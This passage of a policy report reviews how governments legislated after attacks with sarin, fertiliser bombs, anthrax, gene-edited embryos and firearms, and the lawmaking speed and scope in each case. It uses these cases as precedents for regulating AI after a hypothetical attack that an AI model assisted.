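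Japan enacted a law against chemical weapons on 5 April 1995, sixteen days after the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. The *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (Japanese Law Translation, 1995) bans making, possessing or transferring chemical weapons, and controls the manufacture and use of certain chemicals that could go into them. A second law, the *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances*, followed later that month.

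Japan already needed a law on chemical weapons before the sarin attack in Tokyo, because in January 1993 it had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans such weapons worldwide. The attack brought part of that law forward by about two years. According to METI's *Chemical Weapons*, an account by Japan's industry ministry, controls on sarin and similar chemicals took effect on 5 May 1995, without waiting for the treaty to come into force, to prevent another such attack. The treaty came into force in April 1997.

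Aum had already released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. When the cult attacked Tokyo nine months later, Japan still had no law against sarin. The police had spent much of that time suspecting a local resident whose wife was among the victims. Japan could have drawn on a treaty's draft obligations, and sarin had no civilian use, but the authorities had not identified the culprit. It is hard to know how much this mattered compared with the smaller scale of the attack, but Matsumoto shows that a visible atrocity and a prepared solution may not be enough to bring about a law quickly.

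The attack's influence on other governments is much less clear. The treaty needed 65 ratifications and received the last in October 1996, nineteen months after Tokyo. Japan ratified in September 1995, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until April 1997, days before it came into force. Those dates don't suggest a rush, although some governments may have moved sooner than they would have otherwise. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Chemical Weapons Convention marks the 20th year since its historic enactment* includes a timeline showing that the Gulf War sped up the talks and that diplomats finished the text in 1992, before the attack.

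The treaty requires inspections at some ordinary chemical plants, to check that nobody is diverting dual-use chemicals into weapons. The inspections are a real burden on companies, but chemical manufacturers had helped to design them, and the ban itself cost manufacturers almost nothing because sarin had no legitimate market. Japan went on to have one of the largest chemical industries in the world. Its permanent laws have also survived a decline in public concern. Katsumi Nakamura, who led the decontamination of one of the stations, warned thirty years after the attack that "a sense of crisis is fading", according to Jiji Press' *1995 Aum Shinrikyo Sarin Gas Attack Turning Point for SDF*.

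### Fertiliser

A month after the Tokyo attack, Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. He had one main accomplice and no organisation behind him. The bomb was mostly ammonium nitrate, an ordinary fertiliser also used in mining explosives.

Congress passed an antiterrorism law within about a year of the Oklahoma City bombing. The law limited prisoners' appeals, including those of people on death row, and ordered a study of ways to mark explosives so that police could trace them. It did not restrict sales of the fertiliser used in the bomb, which stayed as easy to buy as before. The bombing therefore supports the theory that disasters bring regulation only if any law passed after an attack counts as regulation.

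Congress passed a law on ammonium nitrate in December 2007, more than twelve years after the Oklahoma City bombing. It did so "quietly", according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by Smart Cities Dive, by adding a section to a large spending bill. The section required the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales and transfers of the chemical. Sellers and buyers would have to register, and the government would check them against its list of suspected terrorists.

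The fertiliser industry supported this law, which may be a sign that it was weak. Landscape Architect's *Ammonium Nitrate Fertilizer Regulation* reported that the law left American controls weaker than those in Britain, Germany, Australia, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Bill Albright, a former official of the federal agency that polices explosives, said that it did not really guarantee Americans any security.

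Even this weak law has had little effect, because the rule that would carry it out was never finished. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011) proposed a rule nearly four years after the law passed, and asked the public for advice on several practical and legal issues. In 2015 Bennie Thompson, the congressman who wrote the original bill, urged the department to rewrite its proposal because the market had "changed considerably", according to Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015). In June 2019, eighteen years after McVeigh's death, officials published a technical study to inform the same proposed rule, according to *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department in charge.

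American farmers did move away from ammonium nitrate, mostly to other nitrogen fertilisers such as urea. But that shift began long before the bombing, and an unfinished rule can't have caused it.

The European Union was also slow, but it got further. A 2013 regulation restricted the sale of several bomb ingredients to the public and required shops to report suspicious purchases. A second regulation, in 2019, closed gaps between countries' rules and lengthened the list. One addition was sulphuric acid above a certain strength. Lord Salisbury had complained about the acid in 1883.

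Repeated attacks explain part of the difference. The Irish Republican Army had used fertiliser bombs for decades, and Europe then suffered the London bombings of 2005, a fertiliser bomb in Oslo in 2011, and the attacks in Paris and Brussels in 2015 and 2016, in which the attackers used homemade explosives. The United States had no second attack like the Oklahoma City bombing. In 2013, a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, set off ammonium nitrate and the explosion killed fifteen people. The security rule still stayed unfinished, but it was meant to prevent sales to terrorists rather than improve fire safety.

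European officials also had more to build on than the American bill's supporters, who had no comparable system to copy at home. Several member states already had their own controls, EU governments had agreed in 2008 on a plan to make explosives more secure, and the European Commission had proposed the first regulation in 2010, before the Oslo bombing.

The third explanation is who would bear the burden. American farm and fertiliser groups had resisted stricter controls for years, and the system that Congress eventually chose would have put every farmer who bought the product through a terrorism check. The European rules exempted farmers and other professional users, and restricted people with no lobby, such as householders who wanted to buy strong acid. This looks like the most important of the three explanations, since it accounts for both the long delay in Washington and the weakness of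 the resulting law. But all three factors occurred together in both places, so these two cases can't show how much each one mattered.

### Chemical plants

After hijackers used aircraft as weapons in September 2001, American officials asked what else terrorists could turn into a weapon, and chemical plants were an obvious answer. HSToday, a homeland security news site, describes the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards as a direct response to the attacks. Congress authorised them five years later, in 2006, again in a spending bill.

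The programme identified the most dangerous sites and made their owners secure them. By 2023 it covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. Each site had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and cybersecurity, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. Owners also had to have their staff checked against the terrorist watchlist. The rules did not limit production, although a company might avoid them by keeping smaller stocks.

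Congress had given the programme an expiry date and extended it four times (HSToday, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*). In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for another extension (Axios, *So long CFATS for now*, 2023). Then a single senator, Rand Paul of Kentucky, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired when senators left for their summer recess without extending it.

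Paul argued that national rules favour big companies over small ones, and that "nobody will notice" the lapse. "You think they're going to run out and tear down their fence", he asked in Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. But trade groups that represent both large and small firms wanted the rules kept, partly because only the government can check names against the watchlist. Industry opposition therefore can't explain why this rule lapsed, though it may explain what happened to the fertiliser rule.

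The lapse also turned out to be long. In June 2024 a group of House members, with industry support, tried to restore the programme through the annual defence bill (American Chemistry Council, *Congresswoman Lee's Chemical Security Amendment to NDAA Critical to Defending the Nation*, 2024). More than two years later, GAO found that the programme was still discontinued. The number of CISA staff working on chemical security had fallen from 214 to 52 in a single year, and the agency had cut back many of the voluntary services meant to fill the gap. GAO recommended a voluntary scheme for checking staff against the watchlist, but the Department of Homeland Security declined, citing privacy, legal and resource problems.

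The watchlist checks give a rough idea of what the country lost when the programme ended, a change Paul said nobody would notice. They covered about 500,000 people and identified 13 who were on the list. The government spent around $500,000 a year on them for eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each match, before counting what companies spent. A match doesn't show that someone was planning an attack, so the checks could be seen as either a cheap precaution or a poor return. CISA officials think the loss poses significant risks, but the agency has never assessed the effects of ending the programme and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could use. The government would therefore struggle to tell if security at the plants had become worse.

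Downs expected the programmes that a scare creates to outlast it. This one did for a while, and nearly the whole House still supported it at the end. But it had lost its urgency, so its renewal had to compete for time in the Senate, where one determined opponent was enough to stop it. It is hard to imagine the same outcome a week after an attack on a chemical plant. The temporary law that Salisbury preferred would have exposed the 1883 Act to this danger every few years. A sunset clause forces legislators to look again at what they passed in a panic, but it also lets opponents end a rule by blocking a single renewal.

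The fertiliser law had no such expiry date, but officials never finished its rules, so permanence was not enough either. Britain's Act avoided both problems because it was permanent and could be enforced by police and prosecutors whom the country would employ anyway.

### What the laws left alone

These laws mainly regulated materials, the people who bought or held them, or the places that stored them. None limited how much fertiliser or dynamite the industry could make or stopped a company from inventing a better explosive for miners. The nearest exception is the ban on chemical weapons, which prohibits a whole class of products, though hardly anyone wanted to sell them.

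The evidence that growth continued is strongest for dynamite. For the other cases, we mostly just lack any sign that the laws slowed an industry down. That is weaker evidence, because a small slowdown could easily go unnoticed in the figures for an entire sector, though a large one would be hard to miss. American officials estimate that chemicals go into 96% of the goods the country manufactures, which gives legislators a good reason to target something other than the chemical industry.

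They could find one because a chemical's legitimate buyers are often easy to identify. A seller would expect a farmer to order fertiliser by the tonne, but would have reason to question the same order from a man in a rented flat. A check on buyers therefore scores well on Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio. After the station attack, the closest equivalent would be a law requiring chatbot companies to verify their customers and report suspicious requests. It would probably work less well, because almost anyone has a plausible reason to ask a chatbot about railway stations, and people can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no company sees their requests.

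These cases provide little evidence about whether the kind of attacker matters. The two fastest laws followed attacks or plots by organised groups, and the slowest followed an attack by one man and his accomplice. That would fit the Lord Chancellor's view that a conspiracy justifies more alarm than an individual does. But the chemical plant rules took five years after an attack by al-Qaeda, which was better organised than any of those groups.

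These precedents are also less reassuring than they look, because AI may become much more dangerous from one year to the next. Dynamite was about as dangerous in 1884 as in 1883, so a law that controlled who could have it did not need to control what Nobel did next. An AI model released a year after the station attack might give a killer much more help than the model used in the attack. Legislators who had regulated only customers would then face a larger danger with the same law, and they might have to regulate developers as well.

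## Anthrax and gene editing: stricter rules in a growing field

The laws on explosives and poisons mostly didn't affect the people who improve a technology. Controls on dangerous germs are more likely to affect them, because nearly everyone with a good reason to own plague bacteria is a researcher. If rules on materials can slow a science down, they should do so here. In the United States, the 2001 anthrax attacks were largely responsible for making this research slower and more expensive, but also for a great deal of growth in it.

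Each of the three cases below began with one person, if the FBI is right about the second. The third fits the definition of misuse only loosely, because He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos, broke the rules on purpose but seems to have believed he was helping the children.

| Case | Who was responsible | Time to a law | What it limited | Did it last? | The field afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
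| Plague bacteria, United States, 1995 | Larry Wayne Harris | 11 months | Transfers of listed germs and toxins | Yes, and stricter since 2002 | No sign of a slowdown |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Bruce Ivins, according to the FBI | 22 days from the first public diagnosis; a fuller law after 8 months | Who may possess and use them | Yes, and stricter since 2012 | Money and papers increased; each paper cost more |
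| Gene-edited babies, China, 2018 | He Jiankui, with a few helpers | 25 months to a criminal ban | Implanting edited embryos | Yes | Gene therapy for patients kept growing |

### Plague by mail

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with some training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria. The supplier, the American Type Culture Collection, believed his home was a laboratory and shipped them. Harris then called to complain about the delay, and his remarks about his plans worried the staff, who alerted health officials. Nobody fell ill, and according to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car.

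Prosecutors then found that no law prohibited Americans from owning plague bacteria. The police had also found homemade explosives and hand grenade triggers, but the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria* reported that Harris was charged with receiving stolen property, which carried at most eighteen months in jail. He eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

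An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes the first American controls on transfers of these germs to the difficulty of prosecuting him. That is probably only part of the explanation. The controls were one section of the antiterrorism law of April 1996, which Congress passed after the Oklahoma City bombing. The law limited germs because of a man who had hurt nobody, and it did not restrict the fertiliser used in the bomb. But without the bombing, Congress might not have had a bill to which it could add the germ controls.

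It also helped that a government committee co-chaired by Stephen Morse had already worked out the controls after Harris's arrest. Officials presented its framework to senators seven weeks before the law passed. Congress told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, to write the detailed rule and to keep the germs available for legitimate research.

The American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members for comments. CDC received 67 written responses, most of them favourable, according to its *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996). It published the final rule two months late, whereas the Department of Homeland Security never finished its fertiliser rule.

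The rule covered 42 "select agents", germs and toxins that could do severe harm to public health. Laboratories had to register if they sent or received one, but not if they only kept anthrax they already had.

### The anthrax letters

That gap became important in the autumn of 2001. A week after the 11 September attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to NBC and the *New York Post*. Two more letters, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. At least 22 people contracted anthrax and five died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut.

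A small number of letters caused widespread disruption. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms. One sorting centre in Washington stayed shut for two years and another in New Jersey for more than three. Tests found anthrax in seven buildings on Capitol Hill.

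When the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, the CDC had only a list that was probably incomplete, because it left out anyone who hadn't moved a sample since 1997. Congress acted before it knew who had sent the letters. The PATRIOT Act of 26 October 2001 set a sentence of up to ten years for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred several groups from handling select agents, including felons, fugitives, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and most citizens of countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism.

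The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 began requiring laboratories to register even if they merely possessed a select agent. They also had to admit inspectors and submit the names and fingerprints of everyone who needed access so that the government could vet them.

It is hard to say how much of this the letters caused. The hijackings had killed almost 3,000 people a few weeks earlier, and most of the PATRIOT Act concerned surveillance, money and borders. But the letters brought the danger into legislators' own offices, and Leahy chaired the committee that was negotiating the Act. Germany, by comparison, had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no attack, and Morse notes that it passed no new biosecurity law. However, Germany also had less to fix, because its scientists already needed a state licence to work with dangerous germs, under rules that went back to 1900.

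### The case against one scientist

The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher who became publicly known as a suspect in 2002. The government later settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million. By 2007 new genetic tests had led investigators to a single flask of spores at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than twenty years, had created and maintained that batch. He had spent unexplained late nights alone in the laboratory just before each mailing. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, and the Department of Justice concluded that he had acted alone.

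No jury tested that conclusion. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request. It found that the spores in the letters were consistent with those in the flask, but that the science alone could not establish where they had come from. It also found that the Justice Department had overstated the link. The FBI replied that its case had always rested on the whole investigation. The committee had not examined the rest of the evidence and took no view on Ivins's guilt. A lone insider remains the best-supported explanation, though some scientists still doubt it.

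If the FBI was right, the laws of 2001 and 2002 were aimed at the wrong sort of person, because Ivins was an insider with official access who kept working at the institute for years after the new checks began. Some laboratories, including the army's, started vetting their staff for reliability before the FBI named him, but rules that also bound civilian laboratories came later. A presidential order in July 2010 required officials to identify the most dangerous agents, and since 2012 laboratories that hold those agents have had to keep assessing their staff and brief them every year on insider threats. Morse thinks the finding that the spores presumably came from a federal laboratory was important in shaping these changes.

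So in this case attribution affected the content of the rules more than whether they were made. In Matsumoto, Japan, by contrast, an unsolved sarin attack led to no law for nine months. Perhaps the difference is that the American public already had a culprit in mind. The letters praised Allah and were dated the day of the hijackings, and for a while many people assumed that al-Qaeda or Iraq had sent them.

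Prosecutors also suggested that Ivins was motivated by fear that his failing vaccine programme would close. After the attacks, the programme was "suddenly rejuvenated".

### Money, laboratories and people

Many other programmes also did well. NIAID (2005), the federal institute for research on infectious diseases, put its biodefence funding at $42 million in 2001 and $187 million in 2002. For 2003 the president proposed raising the total to $1.7 billion. *A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines* reports that Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute, called this the largest increase for any single field or disease in the history of its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health. Fauci added that the White House expected results doctors could use.

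Civilian biodefence spending across the whole government rose from about $414 million in 2001 to an estimated $7.6 billion in 2005, which included a one-off $2.5 billion for buying vaccines and drugs. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, put the total from 2001 to 2014 at $78.8 billion, including the 2014 budget request. From 2006 to 2013 the annual figure stayed between $5.4 billion and $5.9 billion in every year but one. Downs would have expected this, because the programmes still had staff, buildings and supporters in Congress long after the fear of anthrax letters had faded.

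Only $13.9 billion of the total went to programmes solely for biodefence. Much of the rest paid for things such as hospital preparedness and basic research on immunity, which the country might have wanted anyway. Some of it may be older spending that was relabelled as biodefence once the term became popular.

Before the anthrax attacks, the United States had five laboratories at the highest level of biological containment, where scientists work with viruses such as Ebola. By 2007 the count was fifteen, including at least one still in planning, according to GAO. Universities ran four of them. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) traced the expansion to the attacks and reported that nobody was in charge of it. Several agencies had each paid for the laboratories they thought they needed, but none had worked out how many the country needed or what the combined risk was.

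At the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people at over 400 registered facilities had permission to handle select agents. The number of people with access had almost certainly grown since the anthrax attacks, even though the attacks were an insider's crime. Nobody knows exactly how much it had grown, because the government did not approve individuals before the 2002 law. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) recorded the worry that more laboratories meant more accidents and more targets.

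Other scientists complained that the boom came at their expense, and 758 of them signed a petition in 2005. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reported their claim that funding for research on bacteria such as anthrax, which are rare or absent in the United States, had risen fifteenfold since 2001, while grants for basic research on bacteria that cause diseases such as tuberculosis and syphilis had fallen by 27% to 41%. NIAID answered that the biodefence money was extra, and that its other funding had grown by more than half since 2000. Both sides could be right, because that other funding covered everything from AIDS to allergies and could rise while grants for ordinary bacteria shrank.

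### What the rules did to the research

Scientists expected the new laws to hurt research. In *Sweeping controls on select agents*, Brickley reported an official estimate that the laws would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first full year. Some well-known researchers announced that they would give up the work.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, collected the research on anthrax and Ebola published before and after 2002, counted papers and authors, and traced who wrote with whom. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the laws do not cover. They also matched the papers to federal research funding and interviewed some of the scientists.

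By most measures the field was healthier after the laws, with more papers, authors, newcomers and participating institutions. Dias and colleagues had expected the work to concentrate in a few large laboratories that could afford the security, but it spread more widely instead. The clear harm was that the research became less efficient.

| Organism | Under the new laws? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
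|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The last row matters because research was getting more expensive everywhere. If *Klebsiella* shows the general trend, dividing by its increase leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and only about 1.5 times for Ebola. The popular claim that the laws made this research up to five times less efficient is therefore too strong, even before considering other objections.

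Some of the extra cost plainly did come from the rules. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, quotes Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, on laboratories that had diverted research money to cameras, guards and walls. In a separate survey that Morse cites, about 40% of researchers said they had used research funds for security upgrades. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, told Grant that new staff now waited six to nine months for access to a high-containment laboratory. In 1998 she had waited about a month. (Her laboratory was also under extra army rules, so the law was not to blame for all of it.)

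But the laws and the money arrived together, so the study can't easily separate their effects. The new money paid for animal experiments and vaccine development, which cost a lot and produce few papers. A sudden increase in funding also tends to reach weaker projects and less experienced people. *Klebsiella* had neither the new rules nor the extra money, so comparing against it doesn't help separate the two. A better comparison would be a germ that received the money but wasn't covered by the rules, if there was one.

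The findings on collaboration are mixed. Researchers in different institutions worked together more, and American and foreign scientists wrote more papers together on Ebola. International collaboration on anthrax shrank, but only in research that did not use live, virulent bacteria, which is hard to explain if the rules on handling those bacteria were the cause. More authors left the field after a short time than in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some may have been graduate students who finished their degrees and moved on.

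It is even harder to say whether the rules prevented any attacks. Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010. None involved a theft, which is reassuring, but nobody has comparable figures from before the rules. Scientists came to accept regulation, at least in principle. In one later survey, 93% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

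### How a field can grow while each dollar buys less

Total output is funding multiplied by the number of papers each dollar produces. Suppose anthrax research received $10 million a year before the attacks and produced 17 papers per million, or 170 papers. If funding rose to $100 million and productivity fell to 3 papers per million, the field would produce 300 papers, about three-quarters more than before, although each paper would cost almost six times as much. (The funding figures are invented.) Output rises whenever funding grows by a larger factor than the cost per paper. For anthrax, funding would have to grow more than 5.7 times.

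Whether the rules slowed the research therefore depends on the comparison. The field moved faster than it had in 2000. With the same money and no rules, it would probably have moved faster still, but it wouldn't have come near the 1,700 papers that the old rate implies, because there weren't enough trained people to write them. Neither comparison quite captures the effect of the attack itself, which led to both the money and the rules. A field with no defensive use would presumably have received only the rules. AI looks more like anthrax research in this respect, because governments already buy it for defence.

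The controls have lasted for a quarter of a century. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an article from April 2026, describes the select agent programme as still in force, and its main criticism is that the programme covers too little synthetic DNA. Newer proposals address a different concern, experiments that make a germ more dangerous. Senators and representatives introduced bills on this in early 2025, and in May of that year, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared, the White House ordered stronger oversight of federal funding for such work, according to GAO.

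### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. Scientists in China and abroad were appalled, because the risks to the girls were unknown, doctors had safer ways to protect them from their father's infection, and the girls could pass any changes to their own children.

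China had the same trouble prosecuting He Jiankui that Ohio had with Harris, because its official guidelines from 2003 forbade what he had done but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

Legislation took longer. A new civil code in May 2020 required research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. In December 2020, 25 months after the announcement, legislators amended the criminal code to make implanting an edited embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison. National ethics guidelines in 2024 ruled out clinical use of edited embryos for the time being. The State Council has since issued a broader regulation on clinical research with new biomedical techniques, effective from May 2026.

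Outside China, the scandal discouraged embryo editing mostly by changing opinion. In 2017 an American expert committee had said that trials of embryo editing might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. In March 2019 a group of prominent scientists, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a worldwide moratorium. That year the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but he was widely condemned and did not go ahead. In the years after He Jiankui's arrest, no other scientist announced the birth of a gene-edited baby.

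There were other reasons for that besides the scandal. Many countries had banned the practice long before, and since 2015 Congress had stopped American regulators from considering an application. The science was also not ready, since edits often missed their target or reached only some of an embryo's cells.

Gene therapy for patients, which can use the same tool, continued. It alters cells in the patient's body, and the change isn't meant to pass to their children. British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, in late 2023. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug designed for him alone, and China approved its first gene therapy for a form of haemophilia.

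Legislators found it easy to ban the editing of embryos and still allow the treatment of patients, because the two are clearly different and hardly anyone was selling edited babies. The scandal also gave patients no reason to fear their own treatment. An earlier death had, because it was an accident in the very treatment that companies hoped to sell. Jesse Gelsinger, an American teenager, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. Regulators then halted trials, investors left, and the field took years to recover.

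The halt to embryo editing now looks less secure. By 2025 several American start-ups were openly raising money to develop the technique, and one, Preventive, had about $30 million. Preventive said it would first establish whether the method was safe. In the same year three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, which would protect their own field from blame for another scandal.

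## Firearms, computer networks and encryption: attacks followed by few limits or looser ones

The laws that followed attacks with bombs, nerve gas and anthrax were often slow or narrow, but none made the dangerous material easier to get. In contrast, some US states have responded to mass shootings by making it easier to carry a gun. Attacks involving computers have led to few new limits.

| Case | Who attacked | Time to a law | What it limited | Did it last? | The technology afterwards |
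|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port Arthur, Australia, 1996 | One man | 12 days to a national agreement; state laws over the following months | Most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns; who could own any gun | Mostly | Almost 700,000 guns destroyed, but the total later recovered |
| Christchurch, New Zealand, 2019 | One man | 26 days | Most semi-automatic guns | Yes | A few pest controllers and collectors may still own them |
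| Bondi, Australia, 2025 | A father and son | 10 days (state), 37 days (national) | How many guns a person may own, and who may own one | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| Morris worm, United States, 1988 | A graduate student | Nearly 6 years | Spreading harmful programs | Yes | Internet grew about twentyfold in four years |
| San Bernardino, United States, 2015 | A married couple | No law on encryption | Nothing | Not applicable | Encryption spread |

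### More bills and looser laws

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, examined what American state legislatures did after mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. Excluding gang and drug crime, they counted 169 incidents in which someone shot dead at least four people, at least three of whom were neither relatives nor partners of the killer. They also collected 20,409 gun bills from the fifty states, of which 3,199 became law.

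They then compared how lawmaking changed in states that had a mass shooting with how it changed over the same years in the other states, a method called difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the shootings. Mass shootings suit this method because they are close to random. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, only unemployment predicted them, and the researchers adjusted for that. When they randomly assigned fictional shootings to states, the effects disappeared.

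In the year after a mass shooting, legislators introduced 15% more gun bills, or about 2.4 more in an average state. The increase was larger when more people died and when television covered the shooting for longer. Mass shootings caused about 0.13% of American gun deaths in those years, but Luca and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each death in a mass shooting affected the number of bills as much as 125 separate gun murders. Mass shootings are therefore focusing events in Birkland's sense.

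Eight people hired for the study, who did not know what it was about, read summaries of all 3,199 new laws and marked each as tightening or loosening limits on guns. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws that loosened limits rose by 115% in the year after a shooting. Under Democratic control, the change was not statistically significant. Laws that tightened limits did not increase significantly under either party.

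The 115% increase probably means only an extra law or so. Pairs of readers agreed that a law tightened or loosened limits in only 37% of cases, and those laws, counting both directions, come to about one per state per year. Some of them mattered, though. Texas trained more teachers to carry weapons after a shooting at Santa Fe High School in 2018, and Tony Tinderholt, a Republican state representative, argued that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns".

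A legislator who believes that sees a shooting as a reason to want more guns in circulation. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined AI companies reasoning in much the same way after a bioweapon attack.

### What the study leaves open

The results show that a shooting can increase legislative activity without making the law stricter, and that the majority party tends to use the occasion to pursue what it already wanted. They don't rule out that shootings lead to stricter laws, because the estimates for tightening laws are imprecise, and such laws did increase under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people. That finding rests on only eleven observations, but those shootings are the closest in the study to the station attack, which killed sixty people.

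The method also can't detect a national response, because it attributes any change that happens in every state at once to the year rather than to the shooting, and the data stop in 2014. In 2018, a former student killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Within 23 days, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts take guns from dangerous people. The same act let some school staff carry guns, and legislators extended that to classroom teachers the next year. In 2022, about a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its first significant gun law in almost three decades.

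Christopher Poliquin, one of the three researchers, had expected something like this. He told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of gun control were becoming better organised and would be ready with specific policies each time the subject made news. But opponents were organising too, and by then more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun laws.

Voters do react a little to mass shootings. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that a mass shooting reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened. A party with a comfortable majority in the rest of the state can lose those votes and still win statewide.

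### Port Arthur and Christchurch

On 28 April 1996, Martin Bryant shot dead 35 people in and around Port Arthur, Tasmania. John Howard, a conservative, had been Australia's prime minister for less than two months. Twelve days later, police ministers from every state and territory agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, buy back the banned ones, register all guns and refuse a licence to anyone without a genuine reason to own a gun, which did not include self-defence. The Australasian Police Ministers' Council's *Special Firearms Meeting* (1996) resolutions still allowed semi-automatics for soldiers, police and certain licensed workers, such as people who kill feral animals.

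Australia's states control gun ownership, so each had to pass legislation to make the agreement law. Some hesitated. In an article reprinted in BMJ's *Gun control lessons from Australia* (2013), Howard recalled telling them that he was willing to hold a referendum to transfer the power to the national government, and the states knew that he would win it.

New Zealand acted almost as quickly. On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister, banned sales of military-style semi-automatics six days later, according to Dawn's *New Zealand votes to amend gun laws after Christchurch attack*. On 10 April Parliament voted 119 to 1 for a permanent ban on most semi-automatics, as 1News' *Parliament overwhelmingly votes for tougher new gun laws in wake of Christchurch* (2019) reported. A second act set up a national register of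 guns in June 2020.

### Why the countries differed

Howard listed several reasons why Australia could do what the United States had not. Its gun lobby was poorer and weaker than the American one, a larger share of its people lived in big cities, and its constitution contained no right to bear arms.

All of that was equally true before 1996. Port Arthur was Australia's thirteenth massacre in eighteen years with at least five victims, according to The Conversation's *The arguments that carried Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*, and the first twelve had not produced a national reform. In 1988 the Labor government of New South Wales rushed through a strict gun law before an election it was already likely to lose. According to Crooked Timber's *Banning guns*, the backlash among rural voters convinced politicians that gun control was too politically risky to pursue. Port Arthur was an exception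 even in Australia, so comparing it with the average American shooting is misleading.

In a book from Sydney University Press, Simon Chapman, a public health researcher who campaigned for the 1996 reforms, argues that they passed because years of campaigning had already made them seem sensible and ministers could take them from a 1990 report by a national committee on violence. He rejects the number of deaths as the explanation because many disasters kill more people than Port Arthur did and change nothing. A campaigner has some reason to credit campaigning, and the American result for shootings with ten or more deaths suggests that the toll matters too. But he is surely right that officials could not have designed a licensing system from nothing in twelve days.

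Who held power also mattered. Howard's coalition held nearly every rural seat, so the gun restrictions came from politicians whom gun owners had elected, and Labor did not want to block them.

Party control therefore explains more than Howard's list does. Australian gun owners who felt betrayed had no major party to turn to, and many voted for One Nation, a new party that promised to reverse the laws. New Zealand's main conservative party also voted for the ban. American gun owners have usually had a major party on their side.

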